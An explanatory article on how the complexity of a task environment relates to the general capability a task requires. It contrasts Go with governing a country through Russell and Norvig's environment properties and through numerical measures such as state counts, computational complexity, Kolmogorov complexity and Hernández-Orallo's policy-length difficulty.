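# How the complexity of a task's environment determines the general capability the task requires

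## What a task environment is, and why Go is compared with running a government

A task environment is the setting in which a person, a program or an organisation carries out a task, together with what counts as success there. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where designers describe the environment before deciding what kind of system the task needs. Describing the environment also helps explain why some tasks require a wider range of abilities than others. A computer program can play Go, the East Asian board game of black and white stones, better than any human while being unable to do anything else. Running a country seems to take ability in economics, law, diplomacy and many other fields. People often explain this difference by saying that a country is a more complex environment than a game of Go, mainly because it is full of people. That explanation may well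 be right, but writers use some of its terms loosely.

### Agents, environments and policies

The usual starting point for defining an agent is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, such as wheels, arms or screens. The definition is broad, and Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts corporations, nations and thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. AI companies now use the word more narrowly. OpenAI means systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare these two definitions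 and conclude that the field has no standard one. Comparing a Go program with a government requires the older, wider sense, which covers both.

Russell and Norvig describe a task environment in four parts: the measure of success, the surroundings, the means of acting and the means of sensing. Their main example is an automated taxi. A successful trip is safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable for the owner. Some of these aims conflict, so somebody has to decide how much speed to give up for a little more safety. The surroundings are roads, other traffic, pedestrians, customers, and occasionally stray animals or potholes. The taxi acts through its steering, accelerator, brake, signal, horn and display. It senses through cameras, sonar, a speedometer, satellite positioning, engine sensors and a keyboard where the passenger types a destination.

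A change to any one part changes the task. A taxi that works only in Southern California seldom has to cope with snow. In *Human Compatible*, his book on AI for general readers, Russell (2019) compares two chess programs. One that plays to win needs to look only at the current position, but one that plays to teach has to keep track of what the pupil understands. The board and pieces are the same, but the pupil's mind is now part of the environment, and no sensor reads it directly.

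A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment. In Go, this is little more than the position of the stones and whose turn it is, while for the taxi it would include the speed of every nearby car and what each driver intends to do. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has perceived. Russell and Norvig's toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its policy is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other one. In principle, a table could hold any policy, with one line for every possible history of perceptions. But the table for chess would need at least $10^{150}$ lines, and the observable universe has fewer than $10^{80}$ atoms, so any real agent must represent its policy far more compactly.

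A *narrow system* performs well on one kind of task and cannot do others without being redesigned. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play checkers. *General capability* is the ability to do well across many different kinds of task, including new ones, without being rebuilt for each. It comes in degrees, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents from highly specialised to general-purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require depth of skill as well as breadth and use a well-educated adult as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. There is also no settled measure of generality. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares,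 who defend the concept in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, call an intelligence more general when it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they concede that they cannot turn this into a formal definition.

### Complexity, difficulty and the capability a task requires

*Environment complexity* is how much in an environment can vary, interact and affect the outcome. *Task difficulty* is how hard it is to reach a stated level of success at a task in that environment. The capability a task requires is the set of abilities an agent needs to reach that level. These three are easy to confuse. Bronnikov and Tsakas (2025), in *A robust measure of complexity*, observe that most of the literature they survey, much of it in economics, treats complexity as a synonym for difficulty. Their own measure also counts how unsure a person is before starting.

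A test from animal psychology shows how much a task's complexity and its difficulty can differ. A dolphin or a sea lion sees two panels of dots and has to choose between them by number. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, describes a version in which the right choice is the panel with fewer dots. Each panel holds between 1 and 16 dots of random size, so the possible displays are practically endless. He then tried a program that cannot count dots. It picks 100 random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. The program chose correctly about 87% of the time, and about 75% with only ten points per panel. Many animal studies accept 80% as success, so the 100-point version passes. It would fail if the threshold were 99%, however many points it used, because a few large dots can cover more of a panel than many small ones. The higher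 threshold makes the task much harder, even though the displays are exactly as varied as before.

Hernández-Orallo builds the standard of success into his definition of difficulty. Write $R(\pi,\mu)$ for the score between 0 and 1 that a policy $\pi$ earns on a task $\mu$, and $\epsilon$ for the shortfall that the tester will tolerate. In its simplest form, difficulty is the length of the shortest policy that scores well enough:

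$$K^{[\epsilon]}(\mu) = \min_{\pi \,:\, R(\pi,\mu)\,\ge\, 1-\epsilon} L(\pi)$$

Here $L(\pi)$ is the number of bits needed to write the policy as a program. A refined version adds the logarithm of the number of computing steps, since a very short program may be impractically slow. The formula doesn't measure the environment itself, so a vast and busy environment gets a low value if a crude rule does well enough in it. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) discusses the extreme case, where an environment is intuitively easy because an agent acting at random already does acceptably.

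A task's difficulty also differs from the general capability it requires. Go is very difficult. Experts had thought such play was at least ten years away when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016 (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). Yet AlphaGo could only play Go. A hotel receptionist on a quiet day answers the telephone, corrects a bill, gives directions and calms an angry guest. None of this is hard by human standards, but a system would need several quite different abilities to do it all. The testing method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) accounts for this difference by using one profile for a task's demands and another for a system's abilities.

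### Russell's comparison of board games and government

On pages 43 to 48 of *Human Compatible*, Russell classifies problems by properties of their environment, such as how much the agent can observe and how far ahead results matter. Board games and puzzles are among the easier ones. The player sees everything relevant, play proceeds in separate steps, each move has a predictable effect, and the rules are known. Russell writes that researchers already had fairly general methods and a solid theory for such problems, and that machines often did better than people.

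By his account, the video game StarCraft is much harder than Go. Players see only part of the map at any time, control hundreds of units over thousands of steps, and may have at least $10^{50}$ possible moves at a given point, compared with about $10^2$ in Go. But its rules are still known, and its world contains only a few types of object.

Running a government is much harder still, and Russell groups teaching molecular biology with it. The state of a whole country, like the state of a student's mind, is mostly hidden. These tasks involve far more objects and more kinds of object. The possible actions have no clear definition, and most of the rules are unknown. Uncertainty is great, and results may take a very long time to appear. Russell judged that researchers had tools for each of these difficulties separately but no general method for all of them together. The systems they built for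 such tasks tended to need a lot of special engineering and to break easily.

Go has about $10^{170}$ positions, according to Russell's *If We Succeed*, so size alone does not explain the contrast with running a government. The game is manageable because a program can work out exactly where any move leads.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that was given the rules of a game and no other knowledge. It started by playing random moves against itself, and a neural network learned from the results to judge positions and suggest moves. A search procedure used the rules to look ahead from each position, and the network then trained on the stronger play the search produced. Within 24 hours the program reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.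 It used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each.

Russell wrote that AlphaZero works only for two-player games that are discrete and observable and have known rules, and that the approach would not work at all for driving, teaching or running a government. Looking ahead requires rules exact enough to compute the next state, and no finance ministry has such rules for an economy. Self-play requires a fresh start for every game, but a country cannot go back and try a different budget. A game also ends in a result that both sides accept, while the results of most governments are disputed.

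*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the need for a perfect model or precise rules as a limitation of the AlphaGo family. But *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that a later program, MuZero, learns the rules during self-play and plans with what it has learned. MuZero still has to play the game many times to learn them.

More importantly, Russell was writing about the systems of 2019, before today's general-purpose language models, which users can give a new task by describing it in words. His claim is about AlphaZero's design and does not apply to systems designed differently. It is also not enough on its own to establish that only a generally capable system could govern.

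### The argument in four premises

Russell offers the comparison as an illustration and does not lay out a formal argument. Spelled out, the common explanation runs like this:

1. Environments differ in complexity, in ways that people can compare.
2. People add more complexity to an environment than most other contents do.
3. A more complex environment calls for broader capability.
4. Governing a country has such an environment, and playing Go does not.

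The conclusion that governing requires broader capability than Go follows from premises 3 and 4. "More complex" is meaningful only if premise 1 is true, and premise 2 is the reason to think a country is especially complex.

Running a government is harder than Go on almost every property Russell names, so the properties support ranking it as the more complex task. They give less support to the general claim that environments can be compared by complexity. For example, Russell and Norvig's table of examples doesn't settle whether chess with a clock is more complex than image analysis. Chess has an opponent and long chains of consequences, but it proceeds in discrete steps. Image analysis deals in continuous quantities, though it has no opponent and no consequences that carry over from one picture to the next.

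Premise 3, the step from complexity to breadth, is the most open to doubt. Russell calls a method more general if it makes fewer and weaker assumptions about the problem. AlphaZero fails at government because its assumptions are false there, which is a reason to want a method with weaker assumptions. But such a method could in principle produce a system that only governs, just as AlphaZero's produced a network that only plays shogi. The step to breadth also requires that governing consist of many unlike tasks, so that any system that did it well would already have broad abilities. This seems likely, but the argument then depends on variety within the task, and other kinds of complexity may not require broad abilities.

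The word "broader" can also mislead. Russell warned in 2022 against picturing AI progress as movement along a single scale of intelligence. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and a chess program plans very well but cannot remember, so neither is ahead of the other. If he is right, a task in a complex environment requires a particular set of abilities rather than a minimum score on one scale, and a system may have some of those abilities and lack the rest.

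Results from language models have complicated this picture a little. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) took 19 models with scores on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. He found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, so models that did well on one test did well on the others. Some of that reflects newer models being better at everything, and the share was 77% once he removed the time trend. On a set of four tests, it fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after models specialised in step-by-step reasoning arrived, though the later group had just four members and Krakauer calls rigorous conclusions provisional. He also studied only language models, and a correlation among them does not put a search engine and a chess program on a common scale. A comparison between Go and government has to cover systems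 as different as those.

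## The properties by which task environments differ

If some environments are more complex than others, they should differ in features that people can check across tasks. Russell and Norvig name seven in *Intelligent Agents*. An environment may be fully or partially observable, single-agent or multi-agent, deterministic or stochastic, episodic or sequential, static or dynamic, discrete or continuous, and known or unknown. In *Human Compatible*, Russell also includes the length of the *horizon*, which is how far ahead an action's results count towards success. Russell and Norvig call their definitions informal, but each property affects what an agent needs in order to do well.

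### Observation and chance

An environment is *fully observable* if the agent's sensors give it the complete state at every moment. In practice, the sensors only need to detect what is relevant to the choice of action. A crossword solver can see the whole puzzle. A poker player can't see the other hands, and a taxi driver can't see what other drivers are thinking, so their environments are *partially observable*. Russell notes that chess, though normally counted as fully observable, isn't quite, because a player may castle only if the king and rook have not yet moved, and the board alone doesn't show whether they have.

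An agent in a partially observable environment usually needs memory. Russell and Norvig show this by removing the location sensor from a vacuum cleaner in a two-square world, so that it can detect only whether the square beneath it is dirty. When that square is clean, always moving left fails forever if the cleaner starts on the left, and always moving right fails forever if it starts on the right. Choosing a direction by coin toss gets it to the other square in two moves on average. A cleaner that remembered its last move would not need the coin, because after moving left it would know that it was in the left square and should move right. Memory is even more useful when the agent also has a *world model*, which it uses to predict how things change by themselves and how its own actions change them.

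Some facts stay hidden from an agent no matter how much it remembers. *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, describes a tutoring program that has to infer what a student knows. A wrong answer may come from distraction or nerves, and a right one may be a lucky guess, so the program can only judge some possibilities more likely than others. Poole and Mackworth think this uncertainty probably complicates reasoning more than anything else on their list. It is also very common. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) class both the everyday physical world and the Internet as partially observable.

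In a *deterministic* environment, the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state. In a *stochastic* one, chance also affects it. Crosswords are deterministic, but taxi driving is stochastic, since tyres burst and engines seize without warning. Russell and Norvig ignore uncertainty that comes purely from other agents' choices, so they count chess as deterministic even though neither player can be sure of the other's next move. Chance is harder to separate from hidden facts. Once a pack is shuffled, the order of the cards is fixed, but players who can't see it still have to treat the next card as random.

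When outcomes depend on chance, an agent has to weigh how likely each one is as well as how good it would be. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* changes the term for such an environment to "nondeterministic" and keeps "stochastic" for models that give probabilities, such as a 25% chance of rain.

### Time

In an *episodic* environment, the agent perceives something and performs one action, and its next decision doesn't depend on what it did before. A robot that checks for defective parts on an assembly line normally judges each part by itself. Chess and driving are *sequential*, because an action can affect every later choice, so the agent has to think ahead. The robot's task also becomes sequential if a large batch of defective parts arrives, because the robot should learn to expect more of them, and earlier parts then affect its later decisions. A chess tournament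 is roughly episodic from one game to the next, although each game is sequential.

How far ahead the agent must think depends on the horizon. Russell gives emergency braking as an example of a short one and chess, at up to about a hundred moves, as an intermediate one. Driving to the airport has a very long horizon if the taxi makes a hundred decisions per second, or 360,000 in an hour. A passenger who planned the same trip as a list of turnings might make only twenty decisions. Similarly, in Poole and Mackworth's example of a dog that comes when called, the treat is almost immediate if coming is a single action, but many decisions away if the dog has to decide where to put each paw.

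They also classify planning horizons by whether they end and whether the agent knows when. A doctor with time for one test before treatment has exactly two stages to plan. A traveller stops planning at the destination but may not know how many steps it will take to get there. A walking robot has to keep its balance indefinitely.

An environment is *dynamic* if it can change while the agent is deciding, and *static* if it can't. A crossword is static because it stays the same however long the solver takes. Taxi driving is dynamic, since traffic keeps moving while the agent decides, and until it decides it is in effect choosing to do nothing. Russell and Norvig call chess with a clock *semidynamic*, because the position stays the same while the player's time runs down.

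A dynamic environment limits how long an agent can usefully think. Poole and Mackworth describe one remedy, an *anytime algorithm*, which can produce its best answer so far whenever the agent needs it. In their illustration, more computing improves the choice of action, but every delay reduces the action's value. The agent does best by acting after about 2.5 units of time. If it waits longer than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess.

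### Quantities and rules

The state of the environment, time, and the agent's perceptions and actions can each be *discrete* or *continuous*. Chess has separate moves and a finite number of positions. A taxi's speed, position, and steering angle vary smoothly. Images from a digital camera are, strictly speaking, discrete, but designers typically treat them as continuous.

An agent in a continuous environment cannot work from a list of every case, so it needs rules that cover ranges of values. Agents in large discrete environments such as chess also need general rules. Poole and Mackworth explain that handwriting recognition systems look for features such as line segments for this reason.

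An environment is *known* if the agent or its designer knows what each action leads to, or with what probability. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that this property describes the agent's or designer's knowledge rather than the environment itself. It is also separate from observability. A solitaire player knows all the rules but can't see the cards that are face down. Someone trying a new video game may see everything on the screen but not know what the buttons do. Taxi driving is mostly known, but driving a rented car in a country with unfamiliar roads and traffic laws is less so.

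In an unknown environment, an agent has to explore and learn. The sphex wasp can't, and her routine works only if caterpillars stay where she leaves them. She drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to fetch it. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will do so dozens of times.

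The measure of success can be unknown too. A taxi driver usually doesn't know in advance whether a new passenger wants a fast ride or a gentle one, and has to learn this from the passenger. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* treats every such task as multi-agent, because the agent learns what counts as success by interacting with someone else.

### When something counts as an agent

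An environment is *multi-agent* if it contains other agents, but it isn't obvious what counts as one. A taxi could treat another car as just an object that obeys the laws of physics, like a leaf in the wind. Russell and Norvig propose counting something as an agent if its behaviour is best described as pursuing a goal whose success depends on what the first agent, here the taxi, does.

A moving car passes this test because its driver wants to avoid a collision, and whether the driver succeeds depends partly on the taxi. Both drivers want to avoid a crash, but they compete if they want the same parking space. An empty parked car fails the test. A chess opponent passes easily, because the opponent wins only if the player loses.

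Medical diagnosis is a less clear case. Russell and Norvig list it as single-agent because it isn't useful to describe a disease as an agent. The course of an illness may well depend on what the doctor does, but biology explains it better than a goal would. However, patients may resist treatment and hospital staff may distrust the diagnosis, and a system that has to deal with them is in a multi-agent environment.

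The word "best" in the test makes the answer depend on the purpose. Poole and Mackworth consider it reasonable to treat other agents as part of nature if they won't react to what the agent does. A taxi planning its route can treat the traffic across a city as a flow, since one more car makes almost no difference. But when it merges into a busy lane, it has to consider how the nearest driver will react.

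Other agents can make it worthwhile to communicate and, in some contests, to be unpredictable. Russell gives an example from football in which Alice takes a penalty against Bob. If she shoots to Bob's right, she scores 25% of the time when he dives right and 70% when he dives left. If she shoots to his left, she scores 65% of the time when he dives right and 10% when he dives left. Always choosing the same side lets Bob hold her to 25% or 10%. Suppose instead that she shoots to his right with probability $p$. Her chance of scoring is then

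$$0.25p + 0.65(1-p) \quad \text{if Bob dives right,}$$

$$0.70p + 0.10(1-p) \quad \text{if Bob dives left.}$$

At $p = 0.55$, both are 43%, so Bob gains nothing by guessing one side more often than the other. Alice needs some randomness in her policy, which would rarely help her without a goalkeeper.

### Five tasks and 192 types

The table below gives the values Russell and Norvig assign to five tasks. The tutor is an interactive program that teaches English. Go played with a clock would have the same values as chess.

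| Task | Observable | Agents | Chance | Episodes | Change | Quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess with a clock | Fully | Multi | Deterministic | Sequential | Semidynamic | Discrete |
| Poker | Partially | Multi | Stochastic | Sequential | Static | Discrete |
| Taxi driving | Partially | Multi | Stochastic | Sequential | Dynamic | Continuous |
| Medical diagnosis | Partially | Single | Stochastic | Sequential | Dynamic | Continuous |
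| Tutoring | Partially | Multi | Stochastic | Sequential | Dynamic | Discrete |

They leave out the distinction between known and unknown environments because it depends on the agent. They write that the hardest environment is partially observable, multi-agent, stochastic, sequential, dynamic, continuous and unknown. Taxi driving has all of these properties, except that its environment is known.

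Taxi driving is at least as hard as the other four tasks in every column of the table, so it seems fair to call it the most complex of the five on these properties. Diagnosis and tutoring cannot be ordered this way, because diagnosis involves continuous quantities but no other agents, while tutoring involves other agents but no continuous quantities. Chess and image analysis cannot be ordered either. Ranking the tasks in either pair would require judging which property matters more.

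Russell arrives at a total number of problem types by multiplying the choices on his 2019 list. Six of them are two-way: full or partial observability, discrete or continuous quantities, other agents or none, predictable or unpredictable outcomes, known or unknown rules, and a dynamic environment or a static one. The horizon has three values, and he uses it in place of the episodic–sequential distinction. The total is therefore

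$$2^6 \times 3 = 192.$$

Russell writes that real problems exist for all 192 types, although researchers outside AI study some of them. For example, keeping an aircraft level is a dynamic, continuous problem with a short horizon that usually falls under control theory. The total depends on how finely the list divides tasks. Poole and Mackworth use ten dimensions, some of which describe the agent's own design, and multiplying their options in the same way gives 6,912 combinations.

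### Limits of the scheme

Many of these classifications depend on where the task begins and ends. Medical diagnosis is sequential in the table because a system may order tests and follow the patient through treatment. If the task is only to choose a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, it is episodic. *Environments and Problems*, a University of Miami course page, gives diagnosis as an example of an episodic task, with each patient as an episode, and also classes card games as episodic. The difference comes from the definition of an episode, which can be a whole case or game on the course page but includes only one action in Russell and Norvig.

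Blair (2018), in *Tasks & Agent Types*, says that playing chess on a physical board would make it a task for an agent with a body, but that people normally treat moving the pieces as a separate task. Any comparison of two environments has to start by settling what each task includes, which is especially unclear for a task like governing.

How certain an agent can be about its situation also depends on the level of detail. Poole and Mackworth imagine a traveller who has flown abroad with a companion they hope to impress. The traveller knows which country they are in and is certain of standing on the ground, but may be lost in the airport and does not know whether the companion is impressed.

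None of the properties separates physical environments from artificial ones, and an artificial environment can be harder than a physical one. A robot inspecting parts on a conveyor belt may be able to rely on constant lighting and familiar parts, and may have only two actions to choose from, accept or reject. A program that trades on auction websites deals with millions of users and billions of objects, according to the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

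The biggest weakness of these properties for comparing complexity is that most have only two values and don't measure degree. A child can master noughts and crosses in an afternoon, yet it gets the same values as Go on all seven of Russell and Norvig's properties. "Partially observable" covers both a solitaire player who can't see a few cards and a tutor who can't see any of what a student is thinking. The list also omits some of the difficulties that Russell finds in governing, such as the number of objects involved.

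## Numerical measures of an environment's complexity

A number could show how much more complex one environment is than another, which properties with only two values can't do. Researchers have tried counting an environment's states and moves, working out how much computation it takes to plan in it, and finding the length of its shortest description. Others measure how long an agent's policy must be to succeed. These measures often rank the same environments differently.

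### Counting states and moves

Russell estimates that Go has about $10^{170}$ positions and backgammon about $10^{19}$. These numbers matter for methods that have to deal with each state separately. Russell writes that algorithms from economics and operations research typically handle up to a million states, while systems that learn from rewards have handled both games. A state count can therefore rule out some methods, but it is much less useful for judging what abilities an agent needs.

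A combination lock with 170 ten-digit dials has $10^{170}$ states, about as many as Go has positions, and only one of them opens it. A wrong combination gives no hint about the right one, so a clever person does no better than someone who turns the dials at random. A machine that had tried a billion combinations a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than one in $10^{140}$ of them. But anyone who has the combination written down can open the lock in a few minutes.

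If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the lock still has $10^{170}$ states, but a person can open it with at most nine turns for each of the 170 dials, or 1,530 in all. The number of states is about the same for this tedious task, for the hopeless task of opening the lock without clicks, and for Go, which people spend their lives learning.

Counts of moves have a similar problem, because they depend heavily on what counts as a single move. Most of the gap between Go's $10^2$ moves per turn and StarCraft's $10^{50}$ or more comes from multiplying together the options for each unit. If a player has 50 units and each can do ten things, there are $10^{50}$ combined moves. If the player commands the units in five groups, there are only $10^5$. The larger number does mean that a program can't consider every move in turn.

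### Worst-case computation

Computational complexity theory measures how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger, taking the hardest case of each size. In the planning problem, the planner is given a table of the environment's states, actions, probabilities and rewards, along with a fixed number of steps no greater than the number of states. It has to determine whether any policy can reach a given average score over those steps.

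If the agent sees the full state, the planner can work backwards. It finds the best last action in every state, then the best action one step earlier, and so on to the start. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion simple calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, so the problem is in the class P. It is also *P-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P.

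If the agent sees only part of the state, its best action may depend on everything it has seen so far. With two possible observations at each step, there are over a million histories after 20 steps. The planner can examine these histories one branch at a time and reuse its memory, but the time needed may grow exponentially. This planning problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Most researchers believe that such problems have no fast general solution, though nobody has proved it.

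Planning is harder still for two or more agents who each see a different part of the environment, even if they share a goal. An agent doesn't know what its partner has seen, so it has to act the same way in situations that the planner can tell apart. The planner can no longer choose actions for one branch at a time and may have to compare complete policies for the whole team. Suppose that two agents each make five decisions between two actions, and that each agent receives one of two observations before every decision after the first. Each agent has about two billion possible policies, which makes about $5 \times 10^{18}$ pairs of policies. Planning for such teams is *NEXP-complete*, which means that it is among the hardest problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time. Provably, no method solves these problems in polynomial time.

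These results give a precise sense in which hidden information and other agents make planning harder. But they describe whole families of problems, and some problems in a hard family are very easy. For example, a task in which two agents must each press a button when their own light comes on belongs to the NEXP-complete family, yet one line of instructions is enough for both. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task et al., 2023) makes a similar point about systems with many interdependent parts, which can be computationally hard in general although most real cases are manageable.

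A problem in P can be impractical to solve if the table is enormous. For Go, the table would need a line for each of $10^{170}$ positions. An environment that requires a lot of computation may still require only one kind of ability.

### Description length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it:

$$K_U(x) = \min_{p \,:\, U(p)=x} l(p)$$

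Here $x$ is the object, written as a string of symbols, $U$ is the computer or programming language, $p$ is a program that outputs $x$, and $l(p)$ is the program's length in bits. A million alternating ones and zeros have a low value because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a value close to a million bits, since it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) explain that changing the language changes the result by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can imitate the other. That amount matters little for long strings but can matter for short ones.

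For an environment, the object is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used this idea to define the intelligence of an agent in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of them.
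- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, so $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is a weight that halves with every extra bit of description.
- $\sum$ means that the agent's weighted rewards are added up over every environment in the set.

The formula scores agents and uses an environment's complexity only to set that environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 30-bit description about one billionth. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also make the formula poorly suited to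 comparing Go with government, because a country would take so many bits to describe that an agent could govern it disastrously with almost no effect on its score.

Another problem with limiting total reward, as Insa Cabrera (2011) points out in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, is that it allows an environment that gives the full reward after the first action and nothing afterwards. Every agent gets the same score in that environment, so the scores provide no information about any of them.

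He also shows why a long description doesn't make an environment difficult. His example behaves without any pattern for 1,000 steps and then repeats those steps forever. Suppose the environment shows a random 0 or 1 at each step and rewards the agent for predicting the next one. Describing it takes about 1,000 bits, because the program has to contain the whole sequence. But an agent with a large memory can record the sequence and play it back. It will guess wrong about 500 times in the first 1,000 steps and never again, so over 100,000 steps it is right about 99.5% of the time.

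An environment with a short description can still pose a hard task. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proves that the shortest best policy can't be much longer than the environment's description, apart from the bits needed to state how many steps the task lasts. This is because a short program, given the description, could simulate every policy and pick the best. But that program might run for longer than the universe has existed, so the theorem doesn't show that the task is easy. Hernández-Orallo mentions chess, in which a player who knows the rules and the opponent's moves still has a great deal to work out.

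The rules of Go fit on a page, and even a perfect opponent has a short description, since a brief program could search every line of play given unlimited time. Go is therefore one of the simpler environments when measured by description length alone. Levin's *Kt*, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, is meant to account for the time such a search takes by adding the logarithm of the program's running time. But a logarithm grows slowly, so a search that spent one step on each of Go's positions would add only about 565 bits.

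### The length of successful policies

Hernández-Orallo measures a task's difficulty by looking at the policies that succeed, rather than by describing the environment. In an example from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells, chosen at random each round, and gets a banana if it presses whichever of three buttons matches the cell. There are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ possible sequences of button presses over 100 rounds, and only one of them earns a banana every time. That sequence is as random as the ball's movements, so it has no short description, but the policy that produces it can be described briefly as pressing the button that matches the ball's cell.

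If the chimpanzee responds only to the current cell, it has three choices of button for each of three cells, or $3^3 = 27$ possible policies. One policy matches all three cells and always earns a banana. Six match two cells, twelve match one and eight match none.

Hernández-Orallo's measure of difficulty depends on how many policies someone would have to draw at random to have at least an even chance of finding one that is good enough. If that number is $N$, the difficulty is

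$$D = \log_2 N.$$

He makes short policies more likely to be drawn, but with only 27 policies, we can give each an equal chance. It takes 14 draws to have a better than even chance of finding the one perfect policy, so the difficulty is $\log_2 14 \approx 3.8$. If two bananas in three is good enough, seven policies qualify. Three draws are then enough, with about a 61% chance of including at least one of the seven, and the difficulty falls to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$. A screen of flickering lights next to the buttons would add enormously to the number of states, but it wouldn't change either figure as long as the chimpanzee ignored the lights.

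Hernández-Orallo tried the measure on artificial environments. Each was a ring of 21 cells containing 0 or 1, which changed at every step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. The agent occupied one cell, could move or alter the cell it was on, and scored more when more 1s were nearby. He generated 1,900 random policies in a simple programming language and ran each for 300 steps, then repeated the experiment with 9,500 policies. The table shows the resulting difficulty of four rules, along with an earlier ranking of how complex a pattern each rule makes without an agent. A tolerance of 25% means a policy only has to get three quarters of the way from the average score to the best one.

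| Rule | Pattern complexity (1 = simplest) | Best score, 1,900 policies | Best score, 9,500 policies | 25% tolerance, 1,900 policies | 25% tolerance, 9,500 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 1 | 8.81 | 10.54 | 8.34 | 9.39 |
| 184 | 2 | 4.88 | 5.44 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| 122 | 3 | 8.01 | 8.73 | 7.38 | 7.55 |
| 110 | 4 | 8.90 | 12.42 | 3.10 | 8.87 |

Rule 164 makes the simplest pattern, yet it was the hardest of the four rules at 25% tolerance in both samples. Description length could not have predicted this, because eight bits are enough to identify any of the 256 such rules. The most dramatic result was that Rule 110 went from the hardest to the easiest when the tolerance rose to 25%, but this is less reliable because it happened only in the smaller sample. The larger sample included a policy that scored 0.81, compared with a best score of 0.74 in the smaller one, so even 25% tolerance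 required a higher score than any policy in the smaller sample had achieved. An estimate of difficulty can therefore be far too low if nobody has found a very good policy.

Of the four kinds of measure, policy length comes closest to the capability a task requires, because it measures what the agent has to contain. It gives sensible results for the clicking lock, which needs only a short rule about turning dials, and for the repeating sequence, provided the tester doesn't count the early mistakes. But it overstates the capability required for the silent lock, because any policy that opens the lock in a reasonable time has to include the combination, which adds about 565 bits of information but no skill.

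A policy's length in bits also doesn't measure the breadth of its abilities. A long policy might contain a dozen different abilities or a single very elaborate one.

### A proposal for comparing different domains

Doctor and colleagues want a measure that would work across fields as different as games, driving and image recognition. They were working on a US military research programme about AI systems that meet unfamiliar situations. One of their examples is an underwater vehicle whose planning software came from a simulator. In the simulator, any change in the vehicle's sensor readings meant something important had changed. In the sea, sensor readings vary all the time, so the vehicle kept making new plans. Its developers solved the problem by grouping similar readings.

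The proposal separates *intrinsic* complexity, which exists whatever agent is doing the task, from *extrinsic* complexity, which depends on the agent's goals, plans and skills. Intrinsic complexity covers both the environment and the possible ways of completing the task, and the complexity of one can be very different from that of the other. A self-driving car has thousands of kinds of object around it, while chess has few, but moving the car forward one yard is far easier than beating a strong chess player. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex but can make the task simpler by blocking a wrong turn.

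Doctor and colleagues suggest looking at three features of a domain. *Dimensionality* is roughly its size, such as the number of states and actions. *Sparsity*, which makes the silent lock so hard, is how rare the successful paths are. *Heterogeneity* is how much the domain varies from one part to another, so an agent may need different skills in different places. Heterogeneity is the most relevant to general capability because it concerns variety directly, whereas a task could be large and sparse without being varied.

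For the extrinsic side, an experiment measured how many layers a neural network needed to balance a pole on a moving cart for 100 or 200 seconds. The network learned under one strength of gravity and then had to balance the pole under another. Balancing it for longer generally took more layers, especially when gravity was stronger than in training. This is close to Hernández-Orallo's approach, but uses the size of the network instead of the length of the policy.

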